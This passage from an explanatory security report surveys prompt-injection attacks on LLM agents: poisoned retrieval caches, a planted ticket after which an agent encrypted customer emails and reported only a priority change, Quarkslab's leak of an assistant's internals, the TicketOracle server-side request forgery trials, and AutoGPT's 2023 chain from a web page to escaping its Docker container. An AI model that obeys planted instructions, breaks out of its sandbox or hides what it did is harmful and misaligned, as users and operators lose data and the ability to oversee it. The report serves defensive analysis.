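A poisoned entry is still a form of indirect prompt injection, but it can reach more people than a planted delivery note. An assistant reads the delivery note when someone looks up that customer, whereas a poisoned entry can reach anyone who asks about the topic, which the attacker chooses. The entry also stays in the store until someone removes it, and deleting the original comment may not remove it because the cache holds its own copy of the text.

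Park gives no figures for how often the service would retrieve a planted entry. The rate would depend heavily on what else the store contains. If the application uses only the closest match, an attacker's entry on a popular topic has to match the query more closely than any of the company's genuine entries.

### Advice that changed within the same company

Park's article on Pandora recommends cleaning users' input, detecting their intent and controlling access strictly, but reports no tests of these measures. The first two look weak on the article's own evidence, since Pandora's classification step was already a way of detecting intent and it let the request for employee records through.

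Trend Micro's research arm, now called TrendAI, has since dropped its recommendation to clean inputs. Its *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* (2026) lists input cleaning among the defences that do not work. Planted instructions are ordinary prose submitted through ordinary forms, so a filter that looks for suspicious characters or fragments of code will not catch them.

The newer articles also describe tests on more models. In one test, an agent that was supposed to set the priority of support tickets read a planted ticket and encrypted every customer's email address with a key that only the attacker had. It then reported only that it had updated the latest ticket's priority. TrendAI reproduced this on six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park describes another test, in which hidden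 text in a passport image made a document-reading agent disclose other customers' records. Park tried this on 13 models from four companies and reports full or partial success against nearly every company's models.

These results are evidence that Pandora is not a fault of just one model. But the researchers were searching for wordings that worked, so the results do not show how often a typical attempt would succeed. They also don't support Park's statement to readers that "Your AI agent is already compromised."

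TrendAI also argues that ordinary database roles are not enough, because the ticket agent had permission to change the email addresses it encrypted. This is a poor example, since an agent that sorts tickets has no obvious need for that permission. In TrendAI's own recommended design, the agent that writes to the database could change only the priority column of the tickets table.

The passport case supports the argument better. The agent has to read and write the passport table to do its work, so TrendAI recommends row-level security that limits the agent to the rows of the customer whose document it is processing.

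### A support assistant's internal data

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a different problem, in which an assistant reveals its internal data to its user. Quarkslab, a French security company, tested a client's customer-support assistant in a red-team exercise, an attack that the target's owner has agreed to. Quarkslab ran the exercise in the client's pre-production environment, where companies try out software before releasing it.

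The assistant refused every direct question about itself. Quarkslab's first 129 attempts all asked for such information in some form, and all failed. The researchers then changed their approach and got the first leak on attempt 131. They made more than 200 attempts in total but never obtained the system prompt.

The assistant did reveal the component that directs questions to different agents, the agents themselves, and the tools those agents called, with the arguments they passed. It also disclosed the output of its safety classifier, which screens messages for misuse, and documents from its knowledge base with their metadata, such as each document's source. Some of these documents were internal procedures for support staff.

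El Yadini's list does not include other customers' records, so the leak was less serious than the theft of employee records in Pandora. It could still help with a later attack, because someone who knows which tools an assistant has and what arguments they take does not have to guess what it can do.

For confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates the leaks on a laboratory copy, the support assistant of an invented health insurer called MediFail Health. Members can see their claims and appointments on a page with a chat window. The copy uses five LangChain agents, four tools, a safety classifier and a vector store with four fictional staff procedures. The system prompt contains a rule against disclosing internal information. Quarkslab did not know which model its client used, so it chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for the laboratory.

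A model can invent convincing internal data, and an outsider testing a client's system may be unable to tell it from real data. In the laboratory, El Yadini could check the model's replies against what the tools had returned. When El Yadini asked about an insurance claim in two ways, the first reply was a normal sentence and the second was the tool's raw output.

El Yadini states that the laboratory is simpler than the client's system and shows how the leak works, but not how often it would succeed. The test on the client's assistant is better evidence than Pandora that such flaws occur in software a company intends to use. But the test covered only one assistant, which outsiders cannot examine, and the attempts were not repeated trials of a single attack, so calculating a success rate from them would be a mistake.

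### Why Quarkslab does not blame LangChain

El Yadini does not blame LangChain, comparing it to a carrier pigeon between the model and the other components. The model needs a tool's result to answer the customer, so LangChain has to pass it on. The leak in the laboratory happened because the application returned the model's output without checking it. Another framework connected in the same way would have delivered the same text.

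LangChain separates tool calls from the text of the model's reply, so an application can hide them from the customer. But the model can still repeat information from those calls in that text.

Tool calls can also end up in replies by accident. In a post on LangChain's forum, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer reported that an agent sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text, including the model's internal markers. The developer suspected LangChain of causing this. The fault may well differ from the one Quarkslab found, since here the call itself appeared in the wrong place. In *Strange tool-call output spoken by the assistant*, another developer reported that a voice assistant running on GPT-5.4 read tool-call output aloud, even though its prompt prohibited revealing tool names, parameters or raw outputs. Both reports are anecdotal,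 and neither mentions an attacker.

### Checking the reply

El Yadini concludes that filtering the assistant's output is the only reliable fix. The system prompt's rule for refusing certain questions failed when a question did not look like one of them. A filter between the model and the customer checks the reply, so no one has to anticipate every question that could cause a leak.

*Recipe — Streaming Tool-Call Guard*, a documentation page for the small agent framework Warlock.js, describes a filter of this type. The filter detects tool calls that the model has written as ordinary text, removes them from what the customer sees, and runs them as if the model had made them properly. It holds back part of the reply while it checks, which causes a slight delay. The page advises against using the filter for agents whose users want structured data, but this is rarely a problem in customer service,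 where people mostly want plain sentences.

An output filter can recognise a tool call fairly easily by its format, but a confidential staff procedure that the model has paraphrased in a friendly paragraph is harder to detect, and a filter that checks only format would miss it. The leaks in Quarkslab's laboratory occurred without any output filter, so they show why one might help but not how much it would catch.

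El Yadini's conclusion is also too strong, because developers can keep some information from the model. A tool that looks up an insurance claim can return the claim's status and date without its internal fields. Procedures meant only for staff can go in a separate store that the customer assistant cannot search. A filter is then necessary only for information that the model needs but the customer should not see.

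Neither company's main recommendation would solve the problem the other described. Stricter database permissions would not have prevented the leaks Quarkslab found if the assistant needed the leaked data for its work. A filter on the chatbot's replies would not have stopped the phishing email in Park's scenario, because the assistant sent it through a separate email function.

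## TicketOracle: an agent that can reach internal web addresses

Many agents have a tool that fetches web pages. When an agent runs on a company's server, its requests come from that server, which can often open pages that outsiders can't. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small concert-ticket website with a chatbot, to measure how easily a visitor can exploit this access.

### Requests from inside the server

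Server-side request forgery is an attack that makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker cannot reach. MDN's developer reference page *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a website that fetches an image from any address a visitor supplies. If the visitor supplies the address of a page on the company's intranet, the server fetches that page and returns it to the visitor.

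OWASP's *C10* (2024), part of a non-profit's security guide, explains why the server can reach more than the visitor can. The server's requests carry its identity and start behind the firewall. Many servers also run programs that accept requests only from the same machine, over the loopback interface. These programs often require no password, on the assumption that anyone who can send such a request already has access to the machine.

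Even if an attacker can't see the response, an error or a delay may reveal which services are running. On cloud servers, a more valuable target is the metadata service, which programs on the machine can use to get settings and access tokens.

A chatbot's tools run on the server, so an outside visitor who can influence which address the model puts in a tool call can choose where the server sends its request. The agent is again a confused deputy, here misusing the access that the server has because of its position in the network.

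### A ticket site with one tool

TicketOracle stores information about concerts, ticket prices and reviews. When a visitor asks about a Metallica concert, the chatbot fetches the data from the site's public API and replies with the price, venue and date. The chatbot's only tool takes a web address, sends a request there without checking the address, and returns the response, cut to a fixed length.

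An administrative API on the same machine holds users' records, including home addresses and phone numbers, and can create or delete users and events. It accepts requests only over the loopback interface. The attacker has no login and can only write in the chat and post text about an event, such as a review. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian assume that the attacker knows about the tool and can guess the names of common administrative pages, which is a common assumption for this kind of attack.

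The deletions in the study were possible only because the administrative API deletes users in response to GET requests, a second weakness that the researchers do not discuss. The tool can send only GET requests, which by convention read data without changing it. An API that followed this convention would have prevented the deletions, but not the leak of users' records.

### Five attacks on seven models

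In four of the five attacks, the attacker writes to the chatbot directly. In the first, port probing, the attacker has the agent contact one of the machine's ports, the numbered entry points where programs accept connections, and the reply shows whether a program is listening there. In the second, a data leak, the agent fetches the users' records and repeats them in the chat. In the third, the agent opens an administrative address that deletes a user or an event, then reports the confirmation. The fourth is a blind version of the third. It uses an address that returns an empty response, so the chat shows no sign of what happened.

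In the fifth attack, the attacker puts the instructions in a review, and the agent reads them when an innocent visitor asks what people thought of the concert. In the researchers' demonstration, the agent summarised the reviews and then listed users' addresses and phone numbers.

The researchers ran the tests in April 2026. This table gives the number of successes in ten trials:

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Deletion | Blind deletion | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
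|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same for every model, so the large differences come from the models. Models were not consistently more likely to refuse the more severe attacks. Gemini 3 Pro never ran a port probe, which does little harm by itself, but it carried out the deletion every time. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 obeyed almost any instruction in the chat but ignored the planted review. GPT-oss never leaked the records to an attacker in the chat, but it followed the review in half of the trials.

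Except in the blind attack, a trial counted as a success only if the agent sent the request and repeated the result to the user. A deletion the agent carried out but didn't mention would therefore count as a failure. For the blind attack, the researchers checked a log on the server.

### A list of allowed addresses in the prompt

A second version of TicketOracle has a hardened system prompt that lists the permitted address patterns and events, and tells the model to refuse requests for anything else. The tool is unchanged and would still fetch any address.

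None of the four direct attacks worked on this version with any model. The model itself had to compare the address with the list and then follow the rule. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches a forbidden address before the model's reasoning can act on it, which would be true of a check in the application's code but not of one the model performs itself.

For the planted review, the researchers wrote a new text posing as an official update to the list. Llama 3.3 followed it in all ten trials, and the other six models never did. The researchers conclude that hardening the prompt strengthened the attack on Llama, raising its successes from six to ten, and blocked it on GPT-oss, where successes fell from five to none. But the review changed along with the prompt, so either change could explain the difference. To separate the two effects, they would have had to test both reviews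 with both prompts.

The Llama result still shows that a list in the prompt can fail completely. The list's success against direct attacks is less certain than it looks, because the researchers don't report trying to adapt those attacks to the list, and adapted attacks defeated similar rules in the earlier SQL experiments.

### Ten trials in one conversation

For each model and attack, the researchers ran all ten trials in a single conversation, so the trials were not independent. By the tenth trial, the model's context contained the nine earlier attempts and its answers to them. A model that has complied or refused once may well continue to do so. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals to probe a port began as long explanations and ended as little more than single words. A real attacker could also open a new conversation after a refusal.

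Ten trials would be few even if they were independent. An attack that works one time in four would still fail in all ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10), so a score of zero out of ten is weak evidence that an attack is rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing AI systems, recommends that testers report confidence intervals and the cumulative success rate, which depends on how similar the attempts are to one another.

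The researchers did not optimise their attacks either, because they wanted to study how agents come to send forged requests, not to find new ways around a model's training. They tried techniques similar to those in the earlier SQL study, but these techniques no longer worked on the newer models. Simply telling a model to ignore its instructions did not reliably override its behaviour. The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore show resistance to fairly ordinary attack texts.

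Better texts can make a large difference. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents in copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal. When they gave the agents malicious goals in plain words, almost all of them refused. They then had an automated attacker refine its texts against GPT-5.1, and tried the successful ones on other models:

| Model and agent framework | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
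|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in OpenAI Agents SDK | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Google ADK | 55.7% | 47.9% |

These attacks had different goals from TicketOracle's, and the rates for GPT-5.2 may be high partly because it is closely related to the model used to refine the texts. Even so, it is very unlikely that GPT-5.2 would still score zero in TicketOracle against an attacker who put in similar effort.

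Attacks succeeded much less often in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by the company Gray Swan AI. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% succeeded. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would have no failures in ten independent trials 95% of the time, so Claude Opus 4.6's clean record in TicketOracle is compatible with a small risk.

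### Open tools in real software

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian deliberately gave the ticket chatbot a tool that fetches any address. Similar tools have appeared in real software, though the design could look rigged because a careful programmer would hardly give one to a ticket chatbot.

NVD's *CVE-2025-2828 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a LangChain toolkit that did not restrict where its web requests went. An attacker could have used it to scan ports, reach local services and read cloud metadata. LangChain fixed this in the next version. LibreChat, an open-source chat application, had a similar flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69222* rates as critical. By default, its agents could reach internal components, including one that came with the standard installation.

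*ToFu* (2026) examines a tool that takes screenshots of web pages for agents. The tool checked only that its input was a valid web address, so an agent that had read planted instructions could use it to capture internal pages or files on the server's disk.

The coding agent Aider asks its user to confirm before it fetches a web address, but *AgentLens* (2026) found that Aider does not check whether the address is internal. In the test, a project's README file presented the address of a cloud metadata service as ordinary documentation, so confirmation would help only if the user recognised the address.

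Coding agents can also write this flaw into new software. In a task from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol had to restore missing functions in a program that serves AI models. It implemented everything the specification named, but its code let the server read any file on its disk. The agent could not determine from the function's code which files the server should read for an unknown user, because that depends on how the operator deploys the server.

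SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports a related flaw in a commercial service. The security engineer Jacob Krut found it in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can set up for a particular purpose. Krut entered an address in the settings for outside services, and OpenAI's server sent a request to its own cloud metadata service. The request returned an access token that could have given access to parts of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. By this account, the settings accepted the address, so Krut did not have to deceive the model. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly fixed it.

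### Old web flaws with a model in front

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian regard server-side request forgery as one case of a general pattern. In their view, the model usually does not create the flaw. It carries the attacker's influence to an ordinary part of a web application, which then trusts what the model has written. They apply this idea to eight known kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | What reaches the vulnerable component | Component that acts on it | Basis |
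|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database query | Database | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page fragment containing a script | Visitor's browser | Documented |
| Template injection | Code for a page template | Template engine | Documented |
| Command injection | An argument in a tool call | Operating system | Documented |
| Missing object-level authorisation | The number of someone else's record | Lookup function | Documented |
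| XML external entity injection | A document that refers to a local file | XML parser | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | An internal web address | Page-fetching tool | Constructed, then tested |
| Cross-site request forgery | A forged request from the user's browser | Assistant's memory | Constructed |

In the documented case of cross-site scripting, an attacker got the chatbot DeepSeek to produce a script, and the chat page ran it. Such a script can read the login token stored in the user's browser. The page would have been safe if it had displayed the model's output as plain text.

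Cross-site request forgery fits the pattern less well. A malicious website makes the user's browser, which is already logged in to an AI assistant, send a request that adds a false entry to the assistant's memory. The model plays no part in this step. It reads the entry later, perhaps when the user asks where to send a payment, so the harm may come long after the user has left the website.

In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) had already described how prompt injection can be combined with several of these flaws. They conclude that neither traditional security tools nor AI-specific defences are enough by themselves. They work for Preamble, a company with a patent on defences against prompt injection. They acknowledge that few studies have measured how often such combined attacks succeed in practice.

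The results from TicketOracle fit the view that the model is mainly a carrier, although GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also made the attack harder. If the site had offered its page-fetching tool as an ordinary web form, anyone could have reached the administrative API every time, without having to persuade a model.

On a conventional website, a review is only text to display and cannot make the server fetch anything. The planted review became dangerous because a model read it and could then call a tool. The missing address check is an old mistake, but in this case the model created a new way to exploit it.

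TicketOracle also tests only the simplest form of the attack, in which the attacker supplies the exact address and the model passes it on. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that attacks through a model are more powerful than the classical kind, because an attacker can state a goal in ordinary language and let the model construct the request. The attacker would then not need to know how the tool works.

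### Chatbots that look up anyone's record

Address checks do not stop an agent from using a legitimate address to retrieve someone else's record. A lookup function may accept an order number without checking whether the person asking placed that order. This flaw is called missing or broken object-level authorisation, or an insecure direct object reference.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public case from 2025 in which a shop's chatbot took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a function that returned the order's details. Neither the chatbot nor the function checked who was asking. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern and visitors could try as many as they liked, so one visitor obtained other customers' email and delivery addresses through requests that read like ordinary customer questions.

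*Artificial Foolishness*, by the testing company Black Lantern Security, describes a similar experience with a client's public chatbot. Every attempt the tester made to break the chatbot out of its limits failed. The chatbot then offered to fetch the first 100 entries of a table, and when the tester accepted, it returned 100 rows of sensitive customer data. The client took the chatbot offline the same day. The chatbot was doing what its developers had built it to do, so a better defence against prompt injection would not have helped.

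In another case, attackers reached an internal API without going through the chatbot. Most McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, where applicants talk to a chatbot named Olivia. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, recounts how Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried prompt injection on Olivia in 2025 and failed, apparently because it could give only preset replies. They then logged in to a test restaurant's account with a default password and found an internal API that returned an applicant's details for a given number, and a different applicant's details when they changed the number. The flaw exposed more than 64 million people's data. Paradox.ai, which makes Olivia, fixed it within about a day of their report.

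*API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes the standard remedy, which is not specific to language models. It advises developers to check permission on every request and to take the user's identity from the login session, not from anything the user sends. Random record numbers also help because they are hard to guess, but they do not replace the check. In a shop's chatbot, the lookup function would search only the logged-in customer's orders, whatever order number the model supplied.

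### Letting the application choose the address

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend the same kind of change for TicketOracle. The model should supply only the name or number of an event. The application should then check that the event exists, build the web address itself and send the request. An attacker might still cause the model to look up the wrong event, but could not use an event name or number to reach the administrative API.

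A short list of allowed addresses works here because a ticket assistant needs very few. An agent that researches topics on the open web needs too many for such a list, so its developer has to write code that checks each address. The researchers advise first converting the address to a standard form, because the same address can be written in several ways, and then rejecting loopback addresses, private networks and unsafe types of link.

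Such checks are easy to get wrong. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) warns developers not to rely on a list of forbidden addresses, because attackers know many ways around one, and recommends a list of permitted addresses instead. Redirects are a common problem because a permitted address can send the server to an internal one, so the application has to refuse redirects or check each new destination. A domain name can also point to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one by the time the server connects.

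Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how researchers bypassed the protection in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building assistants. They reached the metadata service and internal databases in Microsoft's own infrastructure.

### Restricting the network

Network rules can block a forbidden request even if the model and the application have both failed to stop it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend denying all outgoing connections by default and permitting only the destinations the agent needs. They did not test this policy or the application-level checks.

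A firewall at the edge of the company's network would not block TicketOracle's requests to the administrative API, because they use the loopback interface and never leave the machine. The developer would need rules on the machine itself, or could move the page-fetching tool to a separate machine or container with no route to that API. OWASP recommends a separate network for features that fetch remote content, and MDN advises against running them alongside sensitive internal services. Blocking every private address would also block the public event data, which was at a private address in the test, so the chatbot would need an exception for it.

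The researchers also recommend that administrative pages require their own login, wherever the request comes from. OWASP has moved towards treating server-side request forgery as an access-control problem in the same way. Its 2021 list of web security risks gave this kind of attack its own category, and OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) made it part of broken access control. If the administrative API had required a password that the agent did not hold, TicketOracle's open tool could not have leaked or deleted records, but an attacker could still have used the tool to probe ports.

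## AutoGPT in 2023: from a web page to the host computer

In 2023, AutoGPT let a model choose one command after another in pursuit of its user's goal. Unlike TicketOracle's chatbot, which could only open web addresses, AutoGPT could also write and run Python programs. In June of that year, researchers at the security company Positive Security got AutoGPT to run code of their choosing by having it summarise a web page they controlled. In two of the ways people installed AutoGPT, the attack could then take over the host, the computer on which the user had started the program.

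Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes an attack that starts from a web page and reaches the host computer. For it to work, the model had to act on text from a stranger, it needed a command that could run code, the user had to approve that command, and the attack had to escape a container. AutoGPT had some protection at each of these steps except the first, where the model acts on a stranger's text.

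### The demonstration

The researchers ran AutoGPT with GPT-4 and asked it to summarise their web page. They had hidden the text meant for the model, so human visitors saw unrelated content. After reading the hidden text, AutoGPT saved the researchers' code in a file and ran it. By default, AutoGPT asked for approval before each command, so the researchers played a trusting user who believed the plan AutoGPT gave at the start and approved several commands in advance.

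After about a day of refinement, the planted text worked more than 90% of the time, but Positive Security does not report the number of trials. Like the rates for the SQL attacks on GPT-3.5, this rate is for a finished text, so we can infer little from it about first attempts.

Many of the early attempts failed because GPT-4 made mistakes, not because it resisted them. The researchers found it "trivially easy" to make the model attempt what they wanted, but quite hard to make it follow instructions exactly. It would ignore the code they supplied and write its own, or try to run a file that did not exist yet. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 were slightly safer in the SQL tests for much the same reason. A model that gets better at following instructions loses this protection unless its developers also train it to resist instructions from the wrong source.

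### Text from a stranger

AutoGPT had no safeguard designed to stop instructions in web pages from reaching the model, but the way it handled long pages had the side effect of making this harder. A model first summarised the page, and AutoGPT added only the summary to the context of the model that chose the commands. The summary lost most of the page's exact wording, which Positive Security names as by far the biggest problem in conveying specific instructions.

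The researchers found two ways around the summarising step. One used a part of the page that AutoGPT passed on without summarising. The other added separate instructions that made the summarising model return the researchers' wording unchanged. A model that summarises untrusted text has to read it, so an attacker can mislead that model too. Pandora's classification step had the same weakness.

Choosing tasks that seemed to need no outside information was not enough to protect a user, because AutoGPT tended to search the web whenever it met an error, and the results could lead it to an attacker's page. Users could also install plugins that gave it incoming email to process.

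### A command that could run any code

AutoGPT 0.4.2 offered the model 20 commands by default, including several that wrote or ran Python. Shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system, were off unless the user enabled them. The ordinary file commands worked only inside a workspace folder, to keep a confused or manipulated model from damaging the rest of the system.

These limits applied to the commands on AutoGPT's list, but not to a running Python program, which can open files, contact servers and start other programs by itself. Disabling shell commands therefore gave little protection while AutoGPT could still run Python, and the remaining protection had to come from the container.

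GPT-4 sometimes objected to an early version of the researchers' code, which used a Python function considered unsafe, by rewriting the program to display the downloaded code without running it. It never objected when the researchers achieved the same effect by other means. They inferred that the model had picked up warnings about that function from its training data and did not understand the security of its own situation. The episode is weak evidence about what GPT-4 understood, but the model's objections clearly depended more on how the code was written than on what the code did.

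The next safeguard was the user's approval, which was supposed to catch mistakes as well as attacks. Approval protects users only if they read every command and can trust what the screen shows, and AutoGPT could not guarantee either condition.

### A container that could change its own settings

A Docker container has its own file system, so a malicious program inside it should not be able to damage the host's files. But most containers need to exchange some files with the host, and Docker provides bind mounts for this. A bind mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the container, where programs can use it like any other folder.

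A bind mount also gives programs in the container access to files on the host. According to Docker's documentation page *Bind mounts*, these programs can write to the shared files by default, which may let them alter or delete important files on the host. Developers can choose to make a mount read-only.

AutoGPT's official installation instructions had users share only three folders with the container, for the workspace, data and logs. People who built the container from source could easily end up sharing more, because the source code came with its own Docker settings file. This file had the same name as the one in the instructions, but it gave the container write access to the entire project folder, including the settings file itself.

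CVE-2023-37273 let code running inside AutoGPT's Docker container rewrite the settings file that determines which host folders Docker shares with the container and what rights the container has. When the user next started AutoGPT, Docker read the altered settings and the attacker gained control of the host. The researchers' code also shut AutoGPT down, which gave the user a reason to restart it.

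The attack worked because Docker was configured to share the folder, not because of a fault in Docker. Positive Security thought some users, especially developers, probably ran AutoGPT this way, but it had no figures.

The official set-up would have prevented this escape, but malicious code could still have done damage inside the container. It could have read the shared folders and the OpenAI API key. AutoGPT needed the key to call GPT-4, and the official settings passed it to the container with the rest of the user's configuration. The same guide also includes plain Docker commands, introduced with the words "If you dare", that share the whole current folder with the container.

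### Better isolation outside the container

Some users ran AutoGPT directly on the host, without a container. This was in most respects the most dangerous choice, because AutoGPT had all the rights of the user's account, and shell commands, if enabled, ran without a sandbox.

For Python code written by the model, however, this arrangement was safer than the self-built container. AutoGPT ran such code in a temporary container that could reach the workspace folder but no other files of interest, and did not have the API key. When AutoGPT was already inside a self-built container, which separated it imperfectly from the host, it ran the code in that same container. Code that AutoGPT had been tricked into running could therefore reach its files and credentials. Positive Security called this ironic, since one would expect the Docker version to provide more isolation.

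A second fault, CVE-2023-37274, undid much of this advantage. Version 0.4.1 introduced a command that saved Python code to a file and ran it. The model supplied both the code and the file name. AutoGPT wrote the file to the host's disk and then ran it in the temporary container, but it did not check that the name pointed inside the workspace. A name that pointed outside it could make AutoGPT overwrite Python files elsewhere on the host, a flaw known as path traversal.

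Those files included AutoGPT's own program. If an attacker replaced part of it, the replacement would run on the host, with the user's rights, the next time the user started AutoGPT. The temporary container could not prevent this because AutoGPT, working outside it with permission to write to the user's disk, wrote the file for the attacker, as Hardy's compiler had done with the billing records. The generated code therefore did not have to escape the container.

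AutoGPT's older file commands already had the check that the new one lacked. Programmers were making this kind of mistake long before language models existed. An attacker could exploit it from a web page because the file name came from a model that had read the page.

In their GitHub advisory, the maintainers suggested that anyone unable to update should run AutoGPT in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, or in another environment where damaged files would not matter much. In a virtual machine, the attacker could still have overwritten AutoGPT's program, but would have gained control of only the virtual machine, not the computer running it.

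### What version 0.4.3 fixed

Positive Security began experimenting with AutoGPT on 7 June 2023 and reported its first findings on 14 June. Versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 introduced the path traversal flaw on 19 June. The researchers reported it on 20 June, and the maintainers corrected the code on 21 June. Version 0.4.3, released on 28 June, fixed all three catalogued flaws.

| Problem | Set-up affected | Severity (out of 10) | After version 0.4.3 |
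|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading messages on the user's screen (CVE-2023-37275) | All | 3.1, low | Fixed |
| Writable project folder (CVE-2023-37273) | Self-built container | 8.1, high | Fixed |
| File name not confined to the workspace (CVE-2023-37274) | Directly on the host | 7.5, high | Fixed |
| Filter for shell commands can be bypassed | Any with shell commands and the filter enabled | Not rated in 2023 | Remained |
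| Text from a web page can lead to running code | All, given the user's approval | Not rated | Remained |

The scores come from the maintainers' advisories, as listed in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, under *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), *CVE-2023-37274* (2023) and *CVE-2023-37275* (2023). OSV's automatically compiled list of versions with the path traversal flaw must be wrong to go back to 0.1.0, since the description in the same entry dates the faulty command to 0.4.1.

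The US government's vulnerability database gave the writable folder a higher score of 8.8. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2023-37273* (2023), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer security centre, shows that the government's analysts assumed the attack needs no action from the user, while the maintainers assumed it does. The maintainers' assumption fits the study better, because somebody has to restart AutoGPT.

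Both scores classify the attack as local, meaning the attacker already has some access to the machine. This is reasonable for the container fault alone, which matters only once malicious code is running inside the container, but it leaves out how the code got there. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026), a survey that uses AutoGPT's flaws as case studies, traces the same attack back to instructions in a web page. Someone who read only the severity record could conclude that the flaw didn't matter if they let nobody else use their computer.

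The low score for the misleading messages seems fair, because the researchers had hoped to imitate AutoGPT's own notices but could show only text in a different colour.

There is no sign that criminals exploited any of the three flaws. The record for the writable-folder flaw includes an October 2024 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". The assessment covers only that flaw and cannot rule out attacks that nobody noticed.

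### A narrow repair

The maintainers only partly fixed the problem of the writable folder. According to the GitHub advisory, they made two files read-only, the Docker settings and the instructions for building the container. They left the rest of the project folder shared and writable. This stopped the escape that Positive Security had demonstrated, because code in the container could no longer change how it was confined.

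A user who later found the advisory noticed that the container could still write to everything else in the shared directory. In a GitHub report, the user argued that the project should share only selected folders, such as those for data and logs. The official instructions already limited sharing this way. As with web addresses, a list of what is permitted is safer than a list of what is forbidden, because the maintainers may later add a dangerous file and forget to protect it.

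Version 0.4.3 did not fix a similar weakness in the filter for shell commands. Users who enabled shell commands could list the ones that AutoGPT was allowed or forbidden to run. But shell syntax is so flexible that a single line can contain several commands, and Positive Security thought a reliable filter was infeasible as long as AutoGPT accepted the full syntax. The researchers thought the lists might make the model less likely to use certain commands by mistake, but advised users not to rely on them to stop an attacker.

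The warning proved justified a year later, when NVD's *CVE-2024-1881 Detail* reported that the filter in AutoGPT 0.5.0 checked only the first word of each command. NVD scored the flaw 9.8, or critical, and huntr.dev, the bug-bounty platform that had registered it, scored it 8.8. Neither score reflects that shell commands were off by default, at least in the versions Positive Security examined.

### The risk that came from the design

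After the update, a web page could still lead AutoGPT to run an attacker's code if the user approved the command or had turned off approval. Positive Security listed this vulnerability as affecting all versions and saw no reliable way to prevent it, because language models do not cleanly separate data from instructions.

The researchers considered a remedy that Simon Willison had described two months earlier. In this dual-model design, the model that has the tools never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a second model without tools. Ordinary code passes results between the two models without showing their content to the first. If such a program summarises a hostile web page, the page can at worst spoil the summary.

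AutoGPT could not hide command results from the model, as this design does, because its central idea was to use each result in choosing the next command. If it searched for a software library and found that the library was out of date, it was supposed to change its plan. The model therefore had to see the results, which could contain an attacker's instructions.

More recent assessments agree with the researchers on this point. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering on the web (Fortune, 2025). Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026).

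Models have nevertheless become much harder to mislead. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), malicious instructions in tool results and other outside content, the kind of attack AutoGPT was exposed to, succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models in 2.94% to 3.77% of OpenAI's tests. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against the largest of them, Sol, only about 0.05% of the time. Although the improvement is clear, the 90% from 2023 can't be compared directly with these rates, because it describes one text that the researchers had polished for one model and one program, while OpenAI's figures are averages over many attacks.

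Even at a rate of 3%, an agent that can run code still relies heavily on its container for protection. Willison (2026) endorsed the advice that people who leave coding agents unattended should run them in a container, a virtual machine or another sandbox, restrict their network access, and keep home folders, login keys and cloud credentials away from them. The advice on credentials would have been hard for AutoGPT to follow, because it needed its API key to call GPT-4. It could protect the key only by running generated code in a separate container, and in June 2023 it did this only when AutoGPT itself was not running in a container.

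## Tools with more rights than the task needs

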